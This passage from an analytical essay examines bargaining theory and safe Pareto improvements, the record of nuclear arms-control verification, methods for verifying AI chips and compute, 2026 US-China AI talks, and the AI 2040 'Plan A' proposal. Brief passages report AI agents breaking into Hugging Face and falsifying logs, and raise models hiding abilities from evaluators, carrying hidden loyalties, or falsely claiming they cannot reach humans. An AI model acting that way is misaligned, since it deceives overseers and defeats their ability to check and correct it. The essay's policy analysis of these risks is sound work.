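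A historical case suggests how such moves escalate. In the 1750s, Britain and France sent expeditions and built forts in the Ohio River Valley to establish their claims. According to the historian Patrice Higonnet, neither government wanted a war. But local commanders acted in ways their governments had not foreseen, their forces clashed, and neither government felt able to back down. Better information about events on the frontier might have helped, so the case is not a pure example of failure between informed parties.

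### Preferences that act like fixed demands

Some parties will hold out even without having committed to do so. Clifton describes an unforgiving agent as one that would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept any settlement but the one it prefers. If two unforgiving agents want different settlements, they will behave as though they had made incompatible commitments. Neither chose its demand as a tactic, so neither will drop it on learning that the other won't concede.

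Spite also narrows the range. Suppose A and B each subtract half of the other's payoff from their own when they compare outcomes. A now needs at least 56.7 to prefer a deal to racing, and B needs at least 36.7, so the range for A's share shrinks from 50–70 to about 57–63. If each subtracts the other's whole payoff, only the 60 to 40 split remains. If they subtract more than that, no deal is possible.

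Clifton thinks preferences this extreme are unlikely, but training could produce milder versions by accident. If developers select the agents that score highest relative to their opponents, an agent can benefit by giving up some of its own score to reduce an opponent's by more. An AI might also learn from human choices that reflect anger or bias without correcting for either. Developers could look for such preferences and remove the training conditions that reward them.

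### Agreeing to make failure less harmful

The main reply is to make failed bargaining less harmful, since A and B may never agree on a fair split. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer consider people who send representatives to bargain for them. They call a change to the representatives' instructions a safe Pareto improvement if it is certain to leave every party at least as well off as the original instructions would have. It is "safe" because this holds however the representatives would have bargained under the original instructions, so no one has to predict that.

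For example, A and B could tell their negotiators to bargain as they otherwise would, but to draw lots if their demands clash. As before, a lottery that gives A a 0.6 chance of winning leaves each side 10 better off than racing, provided neither can back out of the result.

The difficulty is getting the negotiators to bargain as before. B would have accepted 35 when a clash led to a race worth 30 to it, but once a clash is worth 40, B does better by refusing. Either the negotiators must treat a clash as though it still led to a race, or the parties must improve all the outcomes together so that the incentives stay the same.

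*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how to do the latter in a version of Chicken. Each player can dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. Player 2 can also concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never normally concede, because swerving always gives Player 2 a higher payoff.

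The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper instead, and bind themselves to turn the result into real actions and payments:

| What the players write | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, Player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For instance, if Player 1 writes "dare" and Player 2 writes "swerve", Player 2 actually concedes and Player 1 pays back 3 of the 8. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them both dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The new game therefore has the same strategic structure, and no outcome is worse for either player.

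A fixed agreement might be impossible here, because each player may expect to dare while the other swerves, or claim to expect this as a bargaining tactic. The paper version avoids the dispute, since both should prefer it whatever they expect. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies versions in which observers can detect a broken promise from the players' actions, so the players would not need to read each other's code.

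These proofs assume that players behave the same way in two games with the same structure. That is reasonable in theory, since adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs or changing their units should not affect the player's choices. But a real government might take more risks if the worst outcome were −2 instead of −9.

### A minimum that each side can secure

A and B could also disagree about which improvement to adopt. If A wants the lottery to give it a 0.6 chance and B wants even odds, their demands are again incompatible. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for parties that act through programs that can read each other.

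Reading each other's programs is not enough by itself to prevent incompatible demands. In one example, two AI assistants must choose the same one of three meeting times. The first option is worth 3 and 1 to their employers, the second 1 and 3, and the third 1 each. If the assistants choose different times, both employers get 0. If each employer thinks the other has probably submitted a program that gives in to unconditional demands, each submits a program that unconditionally demands its own favourite time, and the meeting never happens.

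DiGiovanni and colleagues add a step called renegotiation:

1. Each program works out what would happen if both followed their original instructions.
2. If the result is wasteful, each lists better outcomes that it would accept. The list can depend on the other's program.
3. If the lists overlap, an agreed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. If they do not, the original result stands.

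Parties can find a match more easily with lists than with single proposals. If a party's list can depend on the other party's program, it can avoid offering a poor fallback to someone who would have agreed to a better deal. Each party also adds outcomes that leave its counterpart no better off than the counterpart's worst efficient deal, unless the counterpart would already have done better. In principle, the counterpart then gains nothing by becoming more stubborn.

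As a result, each party gets at least what it would receive in its least favourite efficient outcome. In the meeting example, that is 1 each instead of 0. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton point out in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that this guarantee would rule out mutual annihilation if both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated.

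The floor can be very low, however. When A and B disagreed about the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, each side's worst efficient outcome was to get none of the prize, so the floor guarantees each of them 0, which they already get without a deal. It would not necessarily prevent the race worth 50 and 30 either, because both sides prefer that race to conceding everything. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that parties do not always have an incentive to improve on the floor. Their method can protect against disasters worse than surrender, but it cannot guarantee an efficient deal.

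### What the guarantee depends on

The parties must know each other's payoffs and be able to make perfectly credible commitments. They submit their programs without seeing each other's first. Each must also believe that agreeing to renegotiate, or adding the fallback outcomes to its list, will not make its counterpart bargain harder. A party that would lose nothing by accepting more outcomes must choose to accept them.

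The belief about the counterpart is the weakest point. After the paper appeared, Lukas Finnveden objected that the fallback could encourage aggression. If A offers it to any program that renegotiates, B has less to lose by being stubborn and may cut A's preferred deals from its list. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks A could fix this by offering the fallback only if B doesn't respond that way, but says in its agenda that the formal argument still needs checking. It adds that a party that refuses to renegotiate might demand more from those known to be willing.

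Even a safe improvement can encourage larger demands if the parties expect it. In the commitment game, suppose an attempt costs 4, and A and B agree to draw lots only when both attempts succeed. The lottery helps if their demands stay the same, but here it changes them. With the lottery, trying gains each side 5 whatever the other does, so both try. They never race, but together they spend 8 on attempts and keep 92. Without the lottery, there was an equilibrium in which only one side tried and they kept 96.

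The agenda therefore considers conditions that parties might impose before taking part. One is that a party must make the same demands whether or not its counterpart joins the scheme. A stricter condition is that a party must not have raised its demands in the expectation that its counterpart would join. That would be hard to verify, since a government may have raised its demands years before it submitted a program.

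Another proposal is for a developer to give its AI a surrogate goal. This is an extra goal that the AI cares about as much as a real one when it responds to threats, but whose defeat does little harm. An opponent can then threaten the surrogate goal with the same bargaining effect, and less is lost if the opponent carries out the threat. This may work only if the AI adopts the goal before making other commitments. Otherwise, whoever sets the AI's demands will know that threats no longer put much at risk.

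The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to discover such methods by default, but worries that the AIs or their developers may rule them out first. A developer might sensibly forbid its AI from changing its goals without human approval, but this would also prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal in a crisis when it can't reach anyone. The agenda suggests an exception for that case. The exception would need to be narrow, because an AI with hidden aims could falsely claim that it couldn't reach anyone.

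## What the record of verified agreements shows

For decades, governments have bargained over dangerous technology using inspectors, satellites and seismometers, rather than readable programs, to check compliance. Their agreements offer a rough test of whether good verification makes a deal possible and whether it then keeps the deal in force.

| Agreement | What the parties could see | What became of it |
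|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear explosions in the air, under water and in space, from a distance | Still in force |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Declared missile sites and one factory gate on each side, until 2001 | The United States left in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed warheads and launchers, with up to 18 inspections a year until 2020 | Expired in February 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Iran's uranium enrichment, stockpiles and centrifuge workshops | The United States left in 2018 |

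### A ban that stopped where the instruments did

The test ban is the best evidence for the first claim. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. A test in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris, which other countries can collect with aircraft. But an underground test shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and seismologists of the time often couldn't tell the two apart without visiting the site. By early 1963 the Americans wanted at least seven visits a year and the Soviets, who suspected that inspectors would be spies, offered no more than three. In July the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests, and in less than two weeks they agreed to ban all the others.

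Verification was one of several influences on the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments the previous autumn, and public fear of fallout made atmospheric tests the obvious ones to ban first. Still, the two governments were negotiating over atmospheric and underground tests at the same time, and they agreed to ban only the kind they could detect without inspectors.

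Because this left the gap open, the Soviet Union could keep testing underground until 1990 and the United States until 1992. By then seismology had improved greatly, and a 1996 treaty banned all nuclear tests and set up a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations. In 2006 the network detected North Korea's first test, which yielded less than a kiloton. Yet the treaty has never entered into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, partly because some senators doubted that very small tests could be detected and partly because they wanted to keep the option of testing.

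### Iran complied and the United States left

Under the 2015 deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme and the other parties lifted sanctions. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% needed for a weapon, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency could visit the main enrichment plant every day. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months before the deal. Inspectors could therefore expect to catch cheating at declared sites long before Iran had enough material for a bomb.

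The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran's stock of heavy water, which some reactors use, went slightly above the agreed 130 tonnes twice in 2016, and both times Iran sent the excess abroad.

President Trump withdrew in May 2018 anyway. Some critics doubted the verification because they did not expect inspectors ever to get into Iran's military sites. But Trump mainly objected that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups, and that its limits on centrifuges would begin to lapse after ten years. Inspectors could not have fixed these problems. A government that expects its rival to be stronger once the limits end has the motive Powell describes, to act while it is still ahead. Trump also believed that sanctions would give him the leverage to get a better deal.

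The penalties were unequal too. If Iran cheated, any one of the other main parties could bring back UN sanctions, and no veto could stop it. The United States faced no comparable penalty if it withdrew.

Iran stayed within the limits for about another year and then exceeded them in stages, reaching 60% enrichment in 2021. It also began using transparency as leverage, restricting inspectors in February 2021 and removing 27 of the IAEA's cameras in June 2022. When Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Afterwards, the agency could not verify where that uranium was.

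### Two treaties between Washington and Moscow

The INF Treaty worked better in its first decade. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, and the inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The United States says Russia started testing a banned cruise missile in 2008. It made the accusation public in 2014.

Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, explained in 2018 how Russia had developed the banned missile. The treaty allowed tests of some other missiles from fixed launchers on land. Russia flew the new missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each kind of test could pass as legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied this and complained that American launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles.

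American intelligence detected the violation, but Russia did not give up the missile, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. China had never joined, and an American admiral had told Congress that more than 90% of China's land-based missiles would have broken the treaty's limits if it had been a member. Even perfect Russian compliance would therefore have been worth less to the United States than it was in 1987. Defenders of verification can fairly point out that the alleged cheating came after inspections had stopped, though inspectors might have missed it anyway because they had only ever visited declared sites.

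New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. They carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons. They stopped inspecting in March 2020 because of the pandemic but still extended the treaty for five years in 2021. After invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspectors return, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine.

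Putin said that Russia would still keep to the numerical limits, and it seems mostly to have done so. The US State Department assessed that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of 2024. The limits roughly held for several years without inspectors, probably because neither side had much to gain quickly by breaking them and both could still count launchers by satellite. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in November, they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

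### How much four cases can prove

The Iran deal collapsed even though inspectors had confirmed that Iran was complying, so good verification does not guarantee that an agreement will last. Three cases are too few to show how often verified agreements end in a dispute over something other than hidden cheating. If only 37% did, three agreements picked at random would still all end that way about 5% of the time. These three were also not picked at random, and they are not clear-cut, since cheating was at least part of the reason the INF Treaty failed.

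These cases are also famous partly because they failed. An agreement that works quietly attracts less attention, and a negotiation that collapses over inspections leaves no treaty to study. Comparing treaties that have strict inspections with those that don't wouldn't help much either, because rivals who distrust each other demand the strictest inspections, and their agreements are the most likely to break down whatever the inspectors find. The test ban is more informative because the parties and the date stay constant and only what the parties could detect varies.

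All four agreements concern nuclear weapons, which changed slowly while the agreements were in force. A warhead count was still useful a year later, but a count of AI chips might be badly out of date by then.

### What inspectors could check in AI

A large data centre is about as easy to see as a battleship under construction, but the computation inside it is harder to identify than an underground nuclear test.

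| Fact to verify | Can inspectors check it today? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Where the largest data centres are and how much power they can use | Yes, mostly from satellite images and public records | Smaller or disguised sites |
| How many advanced chips the factories make | Yes, if the few manufacturers open their records | Chips that disappear after sale |
| Where a particular chip is | For some recent chips, if the owner cooperates | Who is using it from elsewhere |
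| What a chip has been computing | Only with intrusive access | Monitoring devices that both sides trust |
| How capable an unreleased model is | Partly, by testing it directly | Abilities that the developer or the model hides |
| Which better algorithms a developer has | Hardly at all | An idea leaves no physical trace |

Inspectors can estimate the number of chips in a building from its power supply. An Nvidia H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a 140-megawatt site can run about 100,000 of them. The estimate is less accurate if inspectors don't know which chips are inside, since newer ones do more computation per watt.

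Verifiers can check a chip's location by timing its replies. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a chip answers a trusted server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres and can't be in mainland China. Delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. The method fails if somebody copies the secret key that identifies the chip and answers from another machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built such location software, which customers could choose to install.

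The scale of chip smuggling gives an idea of how much such a tool would catch. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. According to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 smuggled chips would supply 7% of China's advanced computing power, and overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent would supply nearly a third. Location checks would help with smuggled chips but not with rented ones, which are where their owners say they are.

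To learn what chips have been used for, inspectors need a record of the work and a way to check it. One proposal is to attach devices that log the traffic between servers, and then repeat a random sample of the logged computation on a trusted machine. Suppose B's log has 10,000 segments and B has falsified 100 of them to hide a banned training run. If inspectors repeat 1% of the segments, they have about a 63% chance of picking at least one false segment. If they repeat 3%, the chance rises to 95%. Sampling therefore takes little computation, but it only tests chips that have a log, so B could avoid it by training on undeclared chips.

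*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check on large-scale AI development. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. If each method had only a 30% chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would catch it. But a secret site that escaped one method might well escape several, and Baker and colleagues warn that many of the tools don't yet exist or haven't been tested against a determined cheat.

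*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives a more optimistic view of the near term, because physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors who are stationed at a data centre and read its code don't need a tamper-proof chip. But that much access makes the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman identified as severe as it can be, since the inspectors would see nearly everything worth stealing.

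The slowest tool to deploy would probably be a new security feature inside the chips. Designing a chip and bringing it to market takes two or three years, and the old chips remain in use after that. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had been doubling about every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had the feature, the older chips would still supply half of the total after ten months and a tenth after 33. The feature would then cover 90% of computing power about five or six years after design began. Devices that inspectors attach to existing chips should take less time, but both countries would first have to be convinced that the devices contained no backdoor.

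Chinese companies are also moving to Chinese chips. Gulf News reports that Alibaba is training its next flagship model on its own chips and that DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. A feature that only Nvidia adopts will therefore cover less of China's computing power every year. American export controls have encouraged this shift, so they may be making a future agreement harder to verify.

If the test ban is a guide, the two governments could start by limiting what they can already see, such as the number and size of the largest data centres. Developers would then put more effort into algorithms and smaller sites, just as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground. Such a limit might still give the governments more time, but the faster algorithms improve, the less time they would gain.

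### The US-China talks of 2026

Negotiations over AI have not yet reached the stage of counting data centres. Trump and Xi agreed in May to start a new round of talks on AI safety. In July, Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that former American officials valued such talks partly for what they would reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read that report too, and it is unlikely to have made them more open.

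Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept American controls on chip exports out of the discussion. Leaving them out made a small agreement easier, but it also removed the most obvious thing Washington could trade for inspections. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes the meeting as part of the two countries' regular trade talks.

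A few days later both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes their statements. The two match closely, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. The dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits". Neither statement mentions test scores, chip counts or inspections, so for now each side learns only what the other chooses to tell it.

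The incident channel is more concrete. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a July case in which nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide what they were doing. If agents like these got into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing might take it for an American attack. A quick warning could prevent that mistake, and because both governments want to avoid an accidental war, each has some reason to believe the other.

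But a government can report only the incidents it knows about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who those staff would be or what would happen after an alert.

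The channel provides no way to check a warning, and warnings would be hardest to believe in the cases that matter most. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government could report its own attack as an accident, or it might stay silent about an embarrassing accident caused by one of its companies and hope that nobody traced it.

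In November the leaders' statements went a little further. At Shenzhen, Xi called for more coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later described the understanding about human involvement in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included it. TechRadar notes that the two governments would also have to decide which operations count as major military actions. Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ reports that he did not say what they would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

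The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government appeared to have announced any result by early December. Trump and Xi expect to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. He thinks the United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. This is a judgement about leverage rather than verification, so if he is right, better inspection technology alone would not produce a much bigger deal.

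### A truce without inspectors

The same two governments have one agreement that changes their behaviour. Under their trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027, each holds back some tariffs and export controls. The truce needs almost no verification, because companies notice at once when a government blocks a shipment. Either side can enforce it by reimposing its restrictions.

The truce faced a hard test in November, when the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's Commerce Ministry said that this violated what the two leaders had agreed. Both sides could read the new rules, so they disagreed about what the deal meant rather than the facts. China threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need.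 A researcher at the ministry told The Straits Times that Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted.

China could be patient because it kept the minerals and can still cut them off later. A government that paused its AI development might not have that option if its rival used the pause to gain a decisive lead.

The truce also seems to depend on Trump and Xi personally. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump assured Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would avoid trouble while the two men stayed in power. The Iran deal depended on a president's signature too, and his successor ended it.

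### What American companies have promised

Companies have offered more access than governments have, though so far to evaluators and auditors, not to their rivals abroad. In September 2026, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for AI companies to have outside evaluators working inside them. He committed Anthropic to this whatever others did. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match the commitment.

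An evaluator inside a company could test models before release and watch how staff respond to warning signs, which would provide both capability and conduct transparency. But Anthropic and OpenAI would learn about each other only if their evaluators could publish or compare what they found. The pledges are voluntary, and the main deterrent to breaking them is embarrassment. Altman's promise to match Amodei's resembles a conditional commitment, but neither man has bound his company to it.

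The Chinese government would learn even less, because its officials have little reason to rely on an American evaluator whom an American company has let in. The arrangement might help them indirectly. An evaluator could notice incidents that a company would rather not report, and the US government can't warn China about incidents it doesn't know about.

The White House accord of 29 September, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, covers more companies. According to the Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), and other reports, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor can help a board by checking whether its company follows its own rules, but this doesn't make one company's rules as strict as another's. A company that fears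 losing the race could weaken its rules and still pass the audit.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, as NDTV Profit noted in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), so a company that broke it would face bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger. That anger may matter a lot to firms that need export licences and government contracts. But Trump can forgive a breach whenever he likes, so a company deciding whether to hold back can't be sure he would punish a competitor that didn't.

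## The AI 2040 proposal for a transparent US-China deal

A deal that doesn't depend on one president's goodwill needs its own way to punish cheating. The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has tried to design such a deal. Its *AI 2040* scenario calls on the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July. Its central proposal, Plan A, combines very extensive transparency with a threat to destroy computing power.

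The group recommends Plan A but does not expect it to happen. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, reports the group's odds of Plan A or something like it as 5–20%, while Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports them as 3–15%. Friedman also cites the group's estimate that the agreement would have about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6% a year if the risk were constant.

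### How the deal would work

In the scenario, an American president chooses Plan A in 2029, when AI systems are close to taking over AI research. Automating that research could start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster without relying on human researchers. The US and Chinese governments each fear that the other will reach that point first.

The two governments would first declare where their AI chips are. Auditors at the chip factories would track each new chip to a licensed buyer, and sales records would help trace existing chips outside large data centres. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that the governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Each side would have to assume that the other was using the missing 1.5% to build a dangerous military AI. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a covert project would need more than a decade to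 reach an intelligence explosion, so the deal would have to achieve its aims before then.

Meanwhile, they halt training. *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, describes a worldwide pause on new training runs, probably enforced by checking that data centres run only finished models. In the scenario, large-scale AI research stops for about six months in 2029. Inspectors can verify a halt without reading anyone's code, so it reveals fewer secrets than supervised training would.

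When training resumes, companies still own their data centres, but the chips that train new models are on campuses that both American and Chinese auditors monitor. Other data centres may run only approved models. Each government regulates its own companies, and the two governments jointly raise the limit on AI capabilities. They pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI systems match the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

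Under the plan's "total research transparency", almost everything about how companies train models becomes public, including code and experimental results. Model weights and some training data stay secret. To keep the weights from leaking, the plan limits each campus to sending out about one megabyte of data per second, and anyone can read a copy of what is sent.

Astral Codex Ten's claim that stealing the weights over such a slow connection would take decades holds only for enormous models. About 32 terabytes could leave in a year, so a theft would take 20 years only if the weights filled more than 600 terabytes. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter could leave in 12 days if nothing else used the connection. The public copy may therefore matter more than the speed limit, because a thief would have to disguise the weights as ordinary research data.

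The last part of the deal is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. Either side could then destroy the other's new data centres without attacking the other's territory. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a further safeguard, in which each country's chips would work only while the other country kept sending them encrypted "continue" messages. Each country could keep computing power in "cold storage", safe from destruction, up to the amount it had before the deal. If the deal collapsed, both would return to roughly where they started.

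Plan A therefore relies on both transparency and the threat of destruction. Monitoring lets each government see whether the other is cheating, and the threat is supposed to make cheating pointless.

### Four ways to share research

The AI Futures Project compared total research transparency with three alternatives, all of which would let the two governments verify the deal. It also guessed how much algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects.

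| Option | Who can see the research | New training runs? | Algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everyone | Yes | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors at secure sites, with edited reports for others | Yes | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who can't leave the site or send information out | Yes | About 14% |
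| Shutdown | Nobody needs to, because large-scale research stops | No | Nothing new to leak |

The group calls these guesses very rough and hopes that security experts will make better ones. Even total transparency would not leak everything, because some progress consists of better training data, which would stay secret.

Suppose new algorithms made training ten times as efficient, and the percentages measure progress on a logarithmic scale. A covert project would then become about 4.7 times as efficient under total transparency, 2.9 times under filtered transparency and 1.4 times under algorithmic security. Keeping researchers on site would therefore slow a covert project much more than editing their reports would.

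The group still recommends the option that leaks the most information, because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. If only a few officials can see the research, they have to rely on the companies' experts, who have a stake in what the officials conclude. If the research is public, outsiders can challenge a company's claim that a model is safe. More people can also search the logs for cheating, and a company would find it hard to train a hidden loyalty into a model.

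Publication also changes companies' incentives. Suppose a new training method costs 10 to develop. It is worth 30 to a company that keeps it secret, but only 5 if every competitor gets it at once. A company would develop the method only if it could keep it secret. The AI Futures Project applies this argument to "neuralese", AI reasoning that people can't read. Each company may want neuralese as an advantage over the others, even if all of them would be safer without it. If all research is public, that advantage disappears. The effect on governments is probably weaker, because a published method may still have military uses.

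Openness has drawbacks too. A company might avoid testing its models for bad behaviour if it had to publish the results. AI 2040 also expects the leading AI companies and much of the US government to oppose total transparency, since they have the most to lose from it.

A more basic worry is that published research will lead to an algorithm so efficient that it can produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Monitoring large data centres would then be useless. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement therefore wants to restrict what researchers can tell each other. One of the plan's authors replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter pointed out that secrecy would not save the deal, because if American and Chinese inspectors both knew the algorithm, each government could run it without telling the other. The plan tries to slow research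 on algorithms by steering companies towards larger training runs.

### The dispute of 2031

One episode in the scenario tests how much openness can settle. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let an AI system keep learning after its release. Because the research is public, experts around the world notice at once. Continual learning could be worth a lot of money. But regulators approve models by testing them before release, and those tests would mean little if a model could later pick up new abilities. The method would also help covert projects.

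Chinese regulators think it is safe enough, and American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, and the two bargain, threaten and shout. Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

By this point, because of transparency, nobody disputes what the company has found, and each side can check whether the other keeps to the ban. Without that check, Xi's conditional offer would be worth little. But the two governments still disagree about how much risk to accept, and the published research doesn't settle which should give way.

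Suppose China would gain 20 if both sides allowed the method, the United States would gain 30 if both banned it, and each would lose 100 if the deal collapsed. A ban is better overall because the United States gains more from it than China loses. But China could demand up to 30 in return for agreeing, and the United States could offer nothing and threaten to walk out. Even fully informed parties can make incompatible demands like these. China could also claim that the method is worth 28 to it, and no published experiment would disprove that.

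In the AI 2040 scenario, governments ban whatever a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider unsafe. This suggests that transparency is not the main mechanism for deciding what to regulate, although *total research transparency would be nice*, a forum post about the plan, describes it that way.

Plan A would also change those weights. Forethought reports that the United States' share of the world's computing power falls from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20% and everyone else's from 12% to 45%. If bargaining power followed computing power, the United States could outvote the rest of the world at the start but would need allies by the end. An American president who foresees this has a reason to refuse the deal, even if the United States would win the argument in 2031.

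### A deal without a way to decide

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, objects that Plan A is only half an agreement because it explains in detail how governments would see and could destroy each other's computing power, but has almost nothing on how they would decide what to allow. International agreements usually limit threats by setting out a procedure, as the World Trade Organization does for trade disputes. The critic asks whether governments should expect a Cuban Missile Crisis at regular intervals under Plan A.

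The critic doubts that the gap is an oversight. With only two members, a vote can end in a tie, and neither is likely to let other countries break it. Any procedure that the US accepted would probably be rejected by China. There is also little reason to think that the more powerful side will be right about safety.

An AI Futures Project author replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and still thought it had chosen well, but invited others to propose a better procedure. Even without one, the author argued, research transparency and the threat of destruction would be a large improvement on the present situation. The critic answered that governments would be less willing to sign without a procedure for settling disagreements, because they would be putting their economies at a rival's mercy.

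The author is probably right that a deal with a crude way of settling disputes could be better than a race, but that doesn't show that governments would accept such a deal. The critic's example also has a weakness, since power still affects trade disputes despite the procedures for settling them. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019.

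The governments could at least agree on a default. If companies needed approval from both governments before using a new training method, the United States would get its ban in 2031 without threatening anyone. If companies could use any method that both governments had not banned, China would get what it wanted. Neither default needs a neutral judge. The two sides might also find it easier to choose a default before they know which methods each will want to ban. But a government that expected its companies to invent most of the new methods would resist a rule that gave its rival a veto.

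### Would both governments want it?

Friedman mainly objects that verification cannot create a bargaining range if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable. Plan A attracts China by giving it algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier. Washington would object to these same concessions. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as a way to contain China.

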